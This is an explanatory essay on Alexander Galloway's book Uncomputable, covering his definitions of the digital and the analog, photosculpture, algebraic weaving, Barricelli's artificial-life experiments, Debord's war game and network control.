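# Alexander R. Galloway's Uncomputable: Play and Politics in the Long Digital Age

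## What is the book, and what does it mean by "digital"?

*Uncomputable: Play and Politics in the Long Digital Age* is Alexander R. Galloway's book on the history and theory of digital media, published by Verso in November 2021. Galloway is a professor of media, culture, and communication at New York University and a computer programmer. His earlier books include *Protocol* (2004), on how the technical rules of computer networks exercise control, and studies of video games and of interfaces. In *Uncomputable* he looks for digital technique in unexpected places, including a ring of cameras from the 1860s, hand looms and a board game about war.

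In *Flesh and Affect*, a review of the book, the anthropologist Appadurai (2022) traces much of the text to essays that Galloway published between 2004 and 2020 and then reworked. He places the result "between a critique and a manifesto". *Uncomputable* has six parts, with an opening letter from Paris and an afterword on method. The first two parts cover photography and weaving, and the third covers the digital itself. The fourth, "Computable creatures", is about organisms made of numbers. The fifth is about a war game by the French writer and filmmaker Guy Debord, and the sixth is about the black box, a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs.

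Galloway connects these cases through a claim about failure. He wants to show how computation "emerges or fails to emerge", and on his first page he asserts that the failures "constitute the real history of machines". Histories of computing usually move from one new capability to the next, but Galloway asks what a machine could not handle, because he thinks the obstacle helped to shape the machine. Something is computable if a finite step-by-step procedure can work it out, as a Turing machine (the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936) does. Galloway's "uncomputable" covers more than what no such procedure can work out, since he also includes practical limits and lived experience. Calling the failures the "real" history is a strong claim, because a set of well-chosen failures can show that limits mattered in those cases, but hardly that they mattered more than the successes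 did.

Appadurai thinks the contrast itself is wrong. He argues that computation is about recipes, which have no more to do with numbers than cooking or sailing does. Its proper opposite would then be calculation. Identifying the shortest path between two points is computation, while measuring the path's length is calculation. He is right that a procedure need not involve numbers. But long division is also a procedure, and a Turing machine can carry it out, so calculation looks like a kind of computation rather than its opposite.

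### Rebuilding old machines

Galloway studies old machines partly by rebuilding past algorithms and devices in present-day software, a method he provisionally calls re-enactment. In the NYU Steinhardt interview *Media History Told Through Code*, he describes doing this alongside the historian's usual work of reading sources and digging in archives. He restaged a textile whose pattern came from algebra, an artificial-life experiment with short genetic codes, and Debord's 1977 game, which became an app of 49,189 lines of code. He uses the word "software" loosely enough to include Debord's game, which Debord invented without a computer in mind.

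To recreate a program from written instructions, a programmer has to fill gaps that a reader could pass over, or the program will not run. Appadurai reports that Galloway took the scientist Nils Aall Barricelli's pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for the artificial-life experiment and translated, debugged and ran it on his laptop. While a published account of such an experiment contains only the results its author chose to print, a running version lets anyone watch the behaviour, change a rule and see what happens.

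Galloway wanted to build a computer opponent for Debord's game that played like Debord. He began with brute force, where the machine tries every possible move and picks the best. He told NYU Steinhardt that he soon learned the shortcomings of this approach, and he calls the outcome "only moderately successful". He could not have learned this from the rulebook alone, because the rules determine which moves are legal but not how a particular person chooses among them.

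He also has a polemical reason. In Bode and Galloway (2025), *#NOTALLDIGITALHUMANITIES*, a conversation recorded in 2022 with the literary scholar Katherine Bode, he returns to the book's afterword and to scholars who read numbers off an instrument without examining the instrument. He grants that counting the words in *Moby-Dick* could reveal something new about the novel, but says it would reveal nothing new about counting. Rebuilding a machine makes the counting itself an object of study. Bode replied that measuring also remakes its object, so that *Moby-Dick* is a different thing once somebody has counted the word "whale". That ought to apply to re-enactments too, so that a 1950s experiment rerun on a modern laptop is to some degree a new experiment.

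How far this matters depends on what the rebuilder wants to prove. *Digital Ruins and Critical Code Studies* (2025), an article that examines the reconstruction of the early chatbot ELIZA, argues for principles that balance getting a program to work against historical accuracy. The two aims can conflict, since every repair that gets old code running on a new machine is the rebuilder's decision. A successful re-enactment proves that a procedure can produce a certain behaviour, but archival evidence is still needed to establish whether the original machine behaved that way. Galloway's two tracks therefore make most sense as a check on each other.

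### Discrete units and continuous variation

Galloway uses "digital" for any way of representing things by discrete units, with or without electronics. This is broader than the everyday sense, which refers to phones, consoles and the internet. He uses "analog" for representation by continuous variation, or by likeness of proportion. Spelling is digital because replacing one letter turns "cat" into "bat", with no word halfway between them. A sundial is analog because its shadow passes through every position between two hours. A vinyl record is also analog because its groove varies continuously with the sound.

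By that definition the digital must be old, because counting and spelling are old. *What Is the Analog?*, an extract from an essay by Galloway, places the integers and the alphabet near the start of a long series of digital technologies, of which the logic gate and the computer are the most recent. In the book he writes that there is "nothing particularly modern about the digital" (p. 115). The "long digital age" of his subtitle is the history of discrete techniques before electronic computers.

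The vocabulary is much younger than the technique. Fazi, Galloway and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Theory*, recall that John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and other founders of computing were still debating the words "digital" and "analog" at a conference in March 1950. They favour a minimal definition, mediation by discrete units, partly because it doesn't tie the subject to a few companies and places such as Microsoft and Silicon Valley. A drawback is that most of the people in the long digital age would not have recognised the label. But a weaver who passes each thread either over or under another is still working with two values, which is enough to support the historical claim.

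### Ratio and proportion

Galloway gave a stricter account four years after *Uncomputable*, in his chapter of *Digital Theory*, so that account isn't evidence of what *Uncomputable* contains. But he was already using part of it in an October 2021 exchange with the media historian Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan, published as a dialogue, where he used a formula for the analog that he had adapted from Euclid.

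Uncomputable defines the digital as a ratio, a/b, which expresses a thing as a relation between two units of the same kind. The number 4.5 is 9/2, and 7 is 7/1. Both terms must be whole numbers, which means that both are measured by the same unit, one. "Apples/oranges" breaks the rule because apples and oranges have no common unit. Programmers know this requirement as data type. A programming language keeps integers, text characters and true-or-false values apart, and checks types before comparing anything.

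Two further expressions complete the system. A = B lets different things count as equal, as in 7 + 5 = 12. A > B puts any two symbols in order. According to Galloway's chapter of *Digital Theory*, a working digital symbolic order needs only identity, equality and order.

The analog is a likeness between two ratios, a/b ≡ c/d. Galloway illustrates this with a parent and a child who both have big ears. If the parent's ears are 8 centimetres long on a head of 24, and the child's are 6 on a head of 18, the lengths differ, but the ratio of ear to head is one to three in both. Relatives notice this likeness without measuring anything. For Galloway, the resemblance between the pairs matters more than the separate terms.

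A camera obscura, a dark chamber with a small opening that projects an image of the scene outside, works the same way. The image is smaller than the scene but keeps its proportions. The two sides of an analog relation can be made of different materials. Sound can pass from air into a copper wire and back into air, though air and copper share no alphabet.

### What the term leaves out

The word "digital" covers the alphabet, the loom and the phone, but it doesn't cover everything. Galloway's chapter uses a clear exception from arithmetic. The diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, which no ratio of whole numbers equals. If a/b equaled √2 in lowest terms, then a² = 2b², so a would be even and could be written 2k. Substituting gives b² = 2k², so b would be even too. But then a and b would share the factor 2, and the fraction would not be in lowest terms. Anyone can draw the diagonal,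 but digital notation can only name its length, "√2", or approximate it.

Euclid's general theory of ratio, in Book 5 of the *Elements*, is more permissive than that of the philosopher who borrows from him. It covers the side and diagonal of a square even though no unit measures both. The added rule about whole numbers excludes such pairs. A number that falls outside the digital ratio can still be computable. A short program can print √2 to any number of decimal places, which makes it computable in Turing's sense, so the limits of the digital differ from the limits of the computable.

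The boundary is harder to maintain outside arithmetic. In the 2021 exchange, Geoghegan asked whether a/b = c/d is not itself a relation among discrete elements, which somebody had to separate before comparing them. Galloway answered by distinguishing two senses of his term. Digitality I is any distinction, or passage from one to two. Digitality II also requires a fixed stock of discrete symbols, such as the letters or the integers. He concedes that an echo or a mirror image has Digitality I, because there is an original and a copy. But it lacks Digitality II because it involves no such symbols. When vocal cords set the air vibrating, for example, no "cord symbol" turns into an "air symbol".

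Given that concession, Digitality I excludes almost nothing, so a history of it would be a history of almost everything. Digitality II excludes echoes, shadows, moulds and mirrors but still includes the alphabet and the integers. The long digital age is a usable idea only if "digital" has this narrower meaning.

Geoghegan also objected that actual media always mix the digital and the analog, so a purified definition fits no real device. Galloway accepts that most if not all existing technologies are mixtures. His favourite example is the wave, which is continuous but has peaks and troughs that divide it into countable cycles. He defends his definition as an idealisation, as he thinks every definition is. This seems a fair defence as long as the terms apply to operations rather than whole machines. A loom handles its pattern digitally and the tension of its yarn continuously, so calling the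 loom "digital" is shorthand for how it handles the pattern.

Galloway's considered view is that digital and analog are coequal. In the blog post *Is the Analog in the Real?* he argues that both are forms of representation, rejecting the view that the analog is reality and the digital a representation of it. When changes in air pressure become changes in voltage, for example, the voltage represents the sound without symbols. He keeps one asymmetry, placing the analog "on the side of the real", though he admits that the phrase is vague. In *Digital Theory* he allows for other modes, perhaps an infinite number.

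M. Beatrice Fazi, the philosopher who wrote the opening chapter of *Digital Theory*, uses "digital" much more broadly. On her account, a theory stands between thought and world, and it is never identical with what it describes because it abstracts, separating some features from the rest and then joining them again under concepts. The digital also cuts the world into distinct pieces by abstraction, so she concludes that all theory is digital. She extends the claim to thought, because thinking of any kind works through such abstractions. She does not claim that the universe is made of digital information or that thinking is calculation, since she distinguishes the digital from the computational and says that a theory may take the form of poetry.

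Galloway partly agrees with Fazi. He accepts that Western philosophy has been digital for most of its history, but names exceptions, among them Gilles Deleuze and Henri Bergson, who start from continuity. He and Fazi disagree about whether anything can represent the world without dividing it into discrete parts. Galloway thinks the camera obscura does, and that tautology ("A is A") offers thought another way to avoid this division. Fazi replies that just thinking the tautology introduces digital difference into it.

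Part of this disagreement is over what "digital" means. Fazi's conclusion follows almost immediately if it means Digitality I, and Galloway has already conceded that even echoes qualify in that sense. If it means Digitality II, she would have to show that all thinking draws on a fixed stock of symbols, which her argument from abstraction does not do. Digitality II, the narrower sense, is more useful for historical work because it gives a reason to count a weaving pattern as digital and a plaster mould as analog.

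## How did cameras, looms and number experiments compute images?

### Willème's ring of cameras

In Paris around 1860, François Willème devised a way of making statues from photographs, which he called photosculpture. History of Information's *François Willème Invents Photosculpture* dates his studio to 1862–1867. The client stood in the middle of a round room while twenty-four cameras pointed inward, one every 15 degrees. According to a period description in On This Date in Photography's *May 27* (2017), the client stepped onto two numbered discs beneath a plumb line and held a natural pose while the operator counted ten seconds. Finished busts stood on brackets around the wall, and the shadows of the brackets hid the lenses from the client.

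Willème then turned the flat photographs into a solid figure. According to LACMA on Fire's *Meet Auguste François Willème, the Steampunk Genius of 3D Printing* (2022), he made lantern slides from the photographs and projected them on a screen. His workshop traced the outlines with a pantograph, a jointed frame that copies a drawing at a different size. In *Solid Pictures* (2026), Hunt describes the result as silhouettes in wood or clay, which the workshop combined into one figure and cast in bronze or plaster. The whole process took a few days.

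Outlines can define a solid's shape because each one rules out everything beyond it. If a photograph shows empty background beside a shoulder, no part of the body lies along that line of sight, and a sculptor can cut away the material there. Repeating this from every side leaves a block that matches all the outlines. For a perfectly round neck photographed from far away, four cameras 90 degrees apart leave a square block whose corners are 41% further from the centre than the skin is. Twenty-four cameras leave a 24-sided block whose corners stand out by less than 1%, or about half a millimetre on a neck with a radius of 6 centimetres. Extra cameras would not help with a hollow that never shows in outline, such as the inside of an ear, so somebody has to shape it by hand.

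In Galloway's terms, the machine is partly digital and partly analog. It is digital because it has a whole number of viewpoints, with nothing recorded between one camera and the next. Each outline is a continuous curve, and the pantograph resizes it while keeping its proportions, so that step is analog.

Galloway counts photosculpture among the ancestors of 3D computer graphics because of how it treats time and space. Willème took many pictures of one pose from different positions, whereas a film camera takes many pictures in succession from one position. Parikka (2012), in *The Photosculptural Hypothesis*, reports that Galloway called this an early model for "parallel media", and Appadurai summarises the argument as space supplanting time. A 3D computer model also holds an object's shape from all sides at once, so a viewer can choose the angle later. *A Reversed Panoramic Perspective*, a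 study of Willème's process, compares his pavilion to a 3D scanner because both encircle the object. Older panorama buildings put the visitor in the centre, looking out.

Photosculpture does resemble the later technique, but calling it an ancestor normally also implies that later inventors learned from it. Hunt says photosculpture was previously overlooked and credits a 2026 exhibition at Stanford with reviving interest in it. Later inventors are unlikely to have learned from a forgotten technique, so photosculpture looks more like an early solution to the same problem than a direct source of the later one.

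The process had not quite eliminated time either, because the client had to keep still for ten seconds. In 2012, students at Winchester School of Art rebuilt the ring after hearing a talk by Galloway. Parikka, who sat for it, describes a whistle, twenty-four clicking shutters and a support to hold a model's head still.

### Weaving as a two-state grid

On a loom, the lengthwise threads are the warp and the crosswise threads are the weft. At each crossing the warp passes either over or under the weft, so a grid of black and white squares can record the whole pattern.

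Weavers have long used such grids. *Digital Weaving* (Glassner, 2002) explains that a basic draft, the plan for setting up a loom, has four grids. The first assigns each warp thread to one of the frames that lift threads. The second lists the pedal the weaver presses for each row. The third, a small grid called the tie-up, shows which frames each pedal lifts. The fourth is a picture of the cloth, determined by the other three. To fill in a square, the weaver looks up the frame that holds the warp thread and the pedal for that row, and colors the square black if that pedal lifts that frame. Anyone who fills in the fourth grid this way is computing an image, with or without a machine.

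Ada K. Dietz, an American weaver who had taught mathematics, found a way to compute the threading as well. She developed it in 1946 and published it three years later in a booklet, *Algebraic Expressions in Handwoven Textiles*. The idea is to multiply out an algebraic expression and read the letters as an order of threads. Banner Mountain Textiles, a weaver's blog, reports that the booklet itself works through (a + b)², and Schneider, in *Algebraic Expressions of Handwoven Textiles*, sets out the same case:

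(a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² → aa, ab, ab, bb → a a a b a b b b

The weaver then decides what the letters stand for. Dietz described letting one unknown equal the first and second harnesses (the lifting frames) and the other equal the third and fourth. Her own example was a cube, but the same substitution works for the square. If each a becomes "1 2" and each b becomes "3 4", the order for sixteen warp threads is:

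1 2 1 2 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 3 4 3 4

Schneider wove her main samples with the pedals following the same order as the threading. At the scale of blocks, where each letter stands for a small patch of cloth, the design for (a + b)² has a dark square wherever the row letter matches the column letter:

```
    a a a b a b b b
a   ■ ■ ■ · ■ · · ·
a   ■ ■ ■ · ■ · · ·
a   ■ ■ ■ · ■ · · ·
b   · · · ■ · ■ ■ ■
a   ■ ■ ■ · ■ · · ·
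b   · · · ■ · ■ ■ ■
b   · · · ■ · ■ ■ ■
b   · · · ■ · ■ ■ ■
```

The algebra only partly determines the pattern. In ordinary algebra ab equals ba, so the two middle terms could also be written as ab and ba, which would give a different cloth. Dietz's method removes this ambiguity by writing each term in alphabetical order. It also reads 2ab as "abab", although in algebra abab would mean a²b². The procedure is therefore not valid algebra, but it is enough for weaving because it always gives the same result.

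The method has a practical limit because the number of letters grows quickly. With k letters in the bracket and a power of n, the expansion has kⁿ terms of n letters each, or n × kⁿ letters in all. Dietz's best-known piece, based on (a + b + c + d + e + f)², needs 72 letters. The most complex case of this kind that Schneider has woven, with four letters to the fourth power, needs 1,024.

### Is weaving digital?

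Galloway treats nineteenth-century looms as digital because warp and weft give a choice between two states, whereas Appadurai calls weaving "a quintessentially analog practice". In the interview *Alexander Galloway with Andrew Woolbright* (Woolbright, 2023), Galloway says he is convinced that the computer and the loom are fundamentally related, and that a million other people have said so before him. Then Try This' *Weaving Codes*, a British and Danish research project, suggested that weaving was perhaps the first digital art form and asked whether it is a computational process.

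Galloway's definition applies to the pattern but not the yarn, and Appadurai may be thinking of the yarn. Schneider found that changing the yarn was one way to make a different textile from the same formula.

The dispute affects whether the loom belongs in the long digital age. It does if its patterns are digital, but if weaving is analog, the loom could still have influenced computing from outside. Appadurai describes a "rich interaction" between the two, which fits the second account.

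Whether weaving computes is a separate question from whether it is digital. A weaver who copies a chart square by square handles discrete units but calculates nothing, whereas Dietz's expansion is a procedure that produces a result. Appadurai's comparison of algorithms to recipes also applies to weaving, so by his account weaving can follow an algorithm and still be analog.

A geographer who reviewed *Uncomputable* had a different objection, that the book at times becomes a fairly conventional alternative history, recovering neglected people such as loom operators but losing track of its central claim about the limits of computation. This seems fair for weaving. The fact that weavers worked with two values long ago shows who came first, but it doesn't identify anything the loom failed to do or explain how such a failure shaped it.

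### Barricelli's numbers

Failure matters more in the work of Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematician who came to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953. He wanted to study the origin of life by letting numbers reproduce inside the Institute's computer. According to Nautilus, the computer had five kilobytes of memory, and he drew his starting numbers from shuffled playing cards.

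His world was a row of 512 cells, with its ends joined into a ring. Each cell was empty or held a whole number from −18 to 18, which he called a gene. The system is an early cellular automaton, a grid of cells whose contents change in steps by a fixed local rule. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, restate the rule like this:

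1. A number n in cell a copies itself into cell a + n of the next generation. Positive numbers go right and negative numbers go left.
2. If cell a + n already holds a number m in the present generation, n also copies itself into cell a + m. This repeats until n reaches a cell that was empty, or tries the same cell twice.
3. If several numbers arrive in one cell, a collision rule decides what happens. Barricelli called these rules norms. Under the simplest, different numbers destroy each other and leave the cell empty.

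A ring of ten cells is small enough to run by hand. This example starts with a 3, a −2 and a 1, and uses the simplest norm, which lets identical numbers share a cell.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | · | · | 3 | · | · | −2 | · | · | · | 1 |
| 1 | · | · | · | −2 | · | 3 | · | · | · | · |
| 2 | · | −2 | · | · | · | · | · | · | 3 | · |
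| 3 | · | 3 | · | · | · | · | 3 | · | · | −2 |
| 4 | · | · | · | · | 3 | · | · | −2 | · | 3 |

In the first step, the 3 in cell 2 copies itself into cell 5. Cell 5 holds a −2, so the 3 also copies itself two cells to the left of its starting place, into cell 0. The 1 in cell 9 moves one cell right, around the ring, and also lands in cell 0. The two numbers in cell 0 differ, so both vanish. The −2 moves to cell 3.

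In the second step, the two remaining numbers move without meeting. In the third, the 3 in cell 8 lands on the −2 in cell 1 and again makes an extra copy, in cell 6, leaving two 3s and a −2. In the fourth, the same group reappears with the same spacing, two cells further left. It keeps reappearing this way for as long as the program runs.

A 3 alone on the ring only moves from place to place. It multiplies only when it meets a different number, which is what Barricelli meant by symbiosis. Other norms put a new number in the cell after some collisions, such as the sum of the two that collided, and he treated these new numbers as mutations.

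He counted a group of numbers as an organism when it kept reappearing together. In a plain account of the system, the programmer akkartik gives the example of a five-cell pattern, BBGGG, in which each B moves three cells left and each G moves two cells right. The pattern holds together because every cell receives exactly one new letter. A cell can receive a B from three cells to its right or a G from two cells to its left. Those two source cells are five apart, so when the pattern repeats every five cells, they hold the same letter and exactly one of the two moves happens.

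Nautilus describes how, in the first experiments, simple "pests", often single numbers, spread through the ring and ended evolution after a handful of hereditary changes. When Barricelli returned in 1954, he limited the pests to one reproduction per generation and applied different norms to different parts of the ring. Ashford and colleagues report that his large runs, of up to 5,000 generations, tended to end in what he called "organized homogeneity", with one simple organism everywhere and the world repeating itself. He tried to prevent this by mixing norms and running several worlds that exchanged segments.

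Barricelli redesigned his world in response to what went wrong in it, which supports Galloway's claim that failures shape machines. *Creative Evolution*, Galloway's essay on Barricelli, describes him as looking for a balance between pure randomness and a single monoculture. One of these two dangers is unavoidable in the long run. With 37 possible contents in each of 512 cells, the ring has 37⁵¹² possible states, a number of about 800 digits. Because that number is finite and each state fully determines the next, the world must eventually return to an earlier state and then cycle forever unless somebody interferes from outside, and better norms can only postpone this.

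In a paper now available in English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (Barricelli, 2026), Barricelli also argues that survival of the fittest is not enough to start an evolutionary process like the biological one, and proposes symbiosis between genes as the missing principle. But he chose reproduction rules that made symbiosis necessary, so his experiments could show that symbiosis is able to start something like evolution, not that life on Earth needed it. Galloway writes that Barricelli regarded the numbers as true organisms and not as models of life. On that view, the rules were the physics of another world, which makes the experiment more interesting but its relevance to this world harder to establish.

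### The first digital image?

Barricelli also made pictures. According to an extract from Galloway's essay published by Rhizome, each generation became a row of pixels, with the oldest at the top. An organism appears as an area of regular texture, whose width shows the space it occupied and whose height shows how long it lasted.

The printing was partly manual. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils Barricelli "blueprint"* (2018), an archive record, quotes the historian George Dyson on how one image was made. Barricelli sampled five out of every hundred generations, transferred them to punched cards, laid the cards out in an array and contact-printed them onto blueprint paper. The image therefore leaves out 95% of the generations in the period it appears to cover.

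One of Barricelli's prints is nine feet tall. Galloway told Woolbright that he sometimes calls it the first digital image, though he expects art historians to correct him, and that it is at least one of the first. By his own definition, patterned cloth is a digital image too, and weavers were making it long before 1953, so the claim can only be about images from electronic computers. Even then, it depends on what counts as an image, because the Princeton machine stored its data as 32-by-32 grids of charged spots inside cathode ray tubes. Unlike those grids, Barricelli's prints were made for people to look at.

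Barricelli's prints also had a documented influence, which Willème's statues seem to lack. Alvy Ray Smith, co-founder of the animation studio Pixar, came across the prints as a doctoral student researching cellular automata. He told Nautilus that Barricelli got him thinking about computer animation "before I thought about computer animation".

Galloway wrote his re-enactment of the experiment in Processing, a programming language popular with artists. Barricelli used a strip of eight units for each number, which Galloway reduced to a single coloured cell so that eight times as many generations fit in the frame. In his version each organism is a patch of colour, and where two patches touch, a viewer can see turbulence as genes jump from one organism to the other. The colour makes the organisms much easier to find, but viewers in the 1950s had only black and white texture to go by, so his pictures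 are better evidence of how the numbers behave than of what Barricelli saw.

### The replication and translation of 2026

Barricelli was obscure for decades. Mark Bedau, the editor of the journal *Artificial Life*, told *Nautilus* that he had never heard of him. The journal is now publishing an English translation of Barricelli's 1954 paper, first published in Italian in *Methodos*, a periodical that closed in 1964. In *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, Taylor and Bianchi (2026) write that, to the best of their knowledge, the paper was the first publication to describe experiments in computational evolution and artificial life. They think it would have greatly influenced the field if researchers had known of it in the 1980s. This supports Galloway's view that Barricelli was an important and neglected figure.

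Ashford and colleagues reprogrammed Barricelli's system at a workshop in Copenhagen. In one set of runs, they placed ten random numbers in the middle of a ring of 256 cells and followed it for 512 generations. They also compared sparse and crowded starts under the simplest norm. Sparse populations grew gradually into the empty space, while crowded ones collapsed quickly because so many numbers destroyed each other. The group measured how disorderly each generation was and how much information it shared with the others, which Barricelli could not do.

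They then built two versions that Barricelli had only proposed. The first was two-dimensional, and each cell held a pair of numbers that gave a direction of travel. It too settled into repeating patterns that spread. The second replaced numbers with the four letters of DNA. Across 50 runs, strands that could pair up and split soon contained many repeated sequences of six to eight letters, while strands that could only grow at one end rarely did. This fits Barricelli's emphasis on association, though the programmers had again written the association into the rules.

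Barricelli's more ambitious claims remain untested. He wrote that his organisms could repair themselves, and did so more reliably when many of them cooperated. Ashford and colleagues outline a test in which a stray number collides with an organism and the researcher counts how often the organism survives, but they did not run it. They also did not track stable sequences of numbers over time, which an objective count of organisms would require.

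Every step of Barricelli's system is computable, even when the result is surprising. Running the ten-cell ring, for example, takes only addition and a check for collisions. Ashford and colleagues leave open whether his rules are universal, meaning that they could imitate any Turing machine if given unlimited space. If they are, some questions about the long-run behaviour of an endless row would have no general method of solution, but a person could still work out the next generation of a finite row by hand.

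## What politics does Galloway draw from war games and black boxes?

### Debord's Game of War

Guy Debord was the leading figure of the Situationist International, a group of artists and revolutionaries whose slogans covered Paris walls in May 1968. The group broke up in 1972. In 1977 Debord founded a company to produce a board game he had been working on since the 1950s, and a Parisian craftsman made four or five copies in metal. A cardboard edition followed in 1987, along with a book in which Debord and his wife, Alice Becker-Ho, recorded a complete match they had played.

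Two players, North and South, fight on a grid of 20 by 25 squares. *Debord's Nostalgic Algorithm* (Galloway, 2009) lists nine infantry, four cavalry, two artillery pieces and two transmission units, which relay communications, for each side. Each side also has two arsenals, three forts and a mountain range with a pass. Each turn, a player moves up to five units by one or two squares each and may then make one attack.

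The game uses no dice. The attacker adds up the strength of every unit that can hit the target square and subtracts the strength of every unit defending it. According to Situationniste Blog's *le jeu de la game board game 1977* (2017), a margin of one (12 against 11, for example) forces the defender to retreat, and a margin of two (13 against 11) destroys it.

A player wins by destroying either all the enemy's combat units or both of its arsenals. Units also depend on the arsenals for communication. Each arsenal sends out straight lines along its row, column and diagonals, and a transmission unit standing on one of these lines sends out lines of its own. Every other unit must stand on a line or next to a friendly unit that is in communication. Otherwise it goes "offline" and cannot move. In this corner of a board, A is an arsenal, T a transmission unit and I an infantry unit:

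```
T · · x I
· · · · ·
· · · · ·
A · · · ·
```

The line from the arsenal (A) runs up the column to T, which relays it along the row to the infantry unit (I). If the enemy destroys T, I loses contact, because no straight line joins it to A. A friendly unit on square x would restore contact, since x is on the arsenal's diagonal and next to I.

Galloway deduced a third way to win that Debord's rulebook doesn't mention. A player wins by destroying both enemy transmission units and taking every enemy combat unit offline, because offline units can't move back to a line of communication and no transmission unit is left to extend one to them.

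### A nostalgic algorithm

Galloway calls Debord's game an algorithm because it is a finite set of rules that simulates a conflict when players carry them out. It is nostalgic because it depicts eighteenth-century conflict, with professional armies and supply depots. Debord explicitly excluded railways, machine guns and aircraft. Galloway finds the game surprisingly conventional for a man associated with street revolt, since it has no workers' councils and no way to overturn a society.

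Debord admitted that his game left out the weather, troop morale and uncertainty about the enemy's position, but he still maintained that it "exactly reproduces the totality of factors that deal with war". That is hard to accept, because a general who always knows where the enemy is avoids much of the difficulty of war.

Galloway also offers a more sympathetic reading. In *The Game of War*, Galloway (2008) describes the game as "chess with networks". Players must protect an arsenal as they would a chess king, but the arsenal also keeps distant units in action. In the 2009 essay he suggests that the lines of communication are an allegory of the information society growing up around Debord in the 1970s, though he grants that this may be tenuous. It probably is, since armies depended on supply lines long before computers, and Galloway's own footnotes trace the first mention of the game to 1956.

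Other admirers see less nostalgia in it. *Class War Game Movie Mute* (2025), Class Wargames' review of a film about the game, reports that the film presents the real aim as overcoming the conditions that make combat necessary. The film also treats the published match as a portrait of a marriage. This interpretation makes the game sound more like Debord's earlier work, but the rules reward only destruction.

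### What the computer version brought out

Galloway rebuilt the game as *Kriegspiel* with the Radical Software Group (RSG), a collective of programmers and artists. The first version, from 2008, could only be played by two people online because, as RSG explains, Debord meant the game to teach strategy against real antagonists. Becker-Ho responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Rhizome's *Game(s) of War* calls this ironic because the Situationists had let anyone reproduce their texts without credit. But Debord had once hoped the game would sell like Monopoly, so he may not have thought of it as common property.

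Galloway later rewrote the program and added a computer opponent, with limited success. Trying every move worked badly, partly because there were so many to search. There are 6,188 ways to choose five units out of seventeen. Even if each unit could move to only four neighbouring squares, there would be more than six million possible turns and about 40 trillion combinations of a turn and a reply.

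A program also has to reject illegal moves, and Galloway's 2009 essay identifies six in the published match, some of which Stephen Kelly and Jeff Geib had pointed out to him. In one, an infantry unit would have to move two squares when the rules allow one. In the other five, a unit moves after going offline in the same turn. The players and several rounds of editors missed these errors, perhaps because a person might think of the five moves in a turn as simultaneous, while a program has to process them one at a time and check communication as it goes.

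South made all six illegal moves and lost the match. The book doesn't say who played which side. Galloway thinks Debord was South, though many people assume he was North because they expect the inventor to know his own rules. South arranges its units in crosses, ladders and wings, which make good use of straight lines of fire, and Debord drew the same shapes in his diagrams for the rulebook. Galloway compares him to a programmer who understands an algorithm well but still overlooks bugs.

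The comparison with programmers is convincing, but the identification of the player is less certain. Debord's diagrams also show South's army, whose terrain has a wall of mountains and two arsenals far apart on the back row, so the formations might suit that terrain rather than reveal who was playing. Other matches in which Debord is known to have played North would help to decide between these explanations.

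### The hostile reply

Galloway draws a political lesson from the defeat. He contrasts the game with the fate of Aldo Moro, the former Italian prime minister whom the far-left Red Brigades kidnapped in March 1978 and killed 54 days later. Galloway writes that while Moro lay dead in the boot of a car, Debord was at home playing board games and toying with the idea of designing one. The dates in Galloway's own essay contradict that last claim, because Debord had produced the metal edition of his game the previous summer.

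Debord Encore's *Professor Galloway's Latest Stupidities* (2011) reposts a furious reply from February 2009, signed NOT BORED!. NOT BORED! points out that Debord discussed Moro's kidnapping in a letter of 21 April 1978, when Moro was still alive, and wrote three more important letters about Italy that year. Galloway mentions the April letter but still says that Debord "finally" addressed the affair in 1979. He concedes that the killing and the game share only a coincidence of dates. But the letters make it hard to picture Debord as a retired radical absorbed in a war game.

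The reply also attacks the essay's conclusion that the left "will always be deceived in the domain of abstraction". NOT BORED! objects that Galloway treats political movements and art movements as the same thing, and says that Debord opposed both organised leftism and leftist culture. Even without that objection, the conclusion doesn't follow, because one lost board game, played by somebody who may not have been Debord, is no evidence about what the left can do.

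### Control without a centre

Galloway's stronger political argument is about communication. Cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, studies systems that correct themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does when it measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. Tiqqun's 2001 text *The Cybernetic Hypothesis* describes the extension of this idea to society as "a political hypothesis, a new fable". According to this hypothesis, people and institutions are systems that managers can program and reprogram.

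Galloway devotes a chapter in the third part of *Uncomputable* to the cybernetic hypothesis, which he had already defined in an essay. *The Cybernetic Hypothesis* (Galloway, 2014) describes it as a set of assumptions that the world consists of discrete entities, that these entities form systems, and that the differences between them can be made regular. In a call centre, for example, software treats each worker as a separate unit, compares the lengths of their calls and sends out new targets. The workers then adjust, without a supervisor having to know why anyone's calls are long.

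Networks can spread this kind of control across many points. In the 1960s the engineer Paul Baran drew three ways to connect the same dots, and Galloway and Thacker (2004) use them in *Protocol, Control, and Networks* to explain how networks differ. A centralised network joins every point to one hub, a decentralised network has several hubs, and a distributed network has none. If one of nine points is the hub, the network needs eight links, and losing the hub disconnects all the other points. If the nine points instead form a three-by-three grid with neighbours joined, there are twelve links, and losing the middle point leaves the other eight connected in a ring.

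According to Appadurai, Galloway defines a distributed network in *Uncomputable* by equality between points, two-way links, many spare routes and a general lack of hierarchy. His main example is the internet. By this standard, Debord's "chess with networks" is decentralised rather than distributed, because every line begins at one of two arsenals.

Galloway has argued since *Protocol* that a distributed network, which has no central hub, can still exert control. According to boundary 2 online's summary, he compares it with the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates feel permanently visible. He treats the network as the emblem of a society that controls people, as the panopticon was of one that disciplined them. Any computer can join the internet, but it has to format its messages according to shared technical standards. Nobody has to enforce these standards, since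 a computer that ignores them can't communicate.

This shows that rules can work without a commander, but not yet that they dominate anyone. Grammar also restricts its users, but it allows them to communicate. A standard becomes a means of power when somebody can use it to watch, exclude or charge people, so we also have to ask who owns the equipment.

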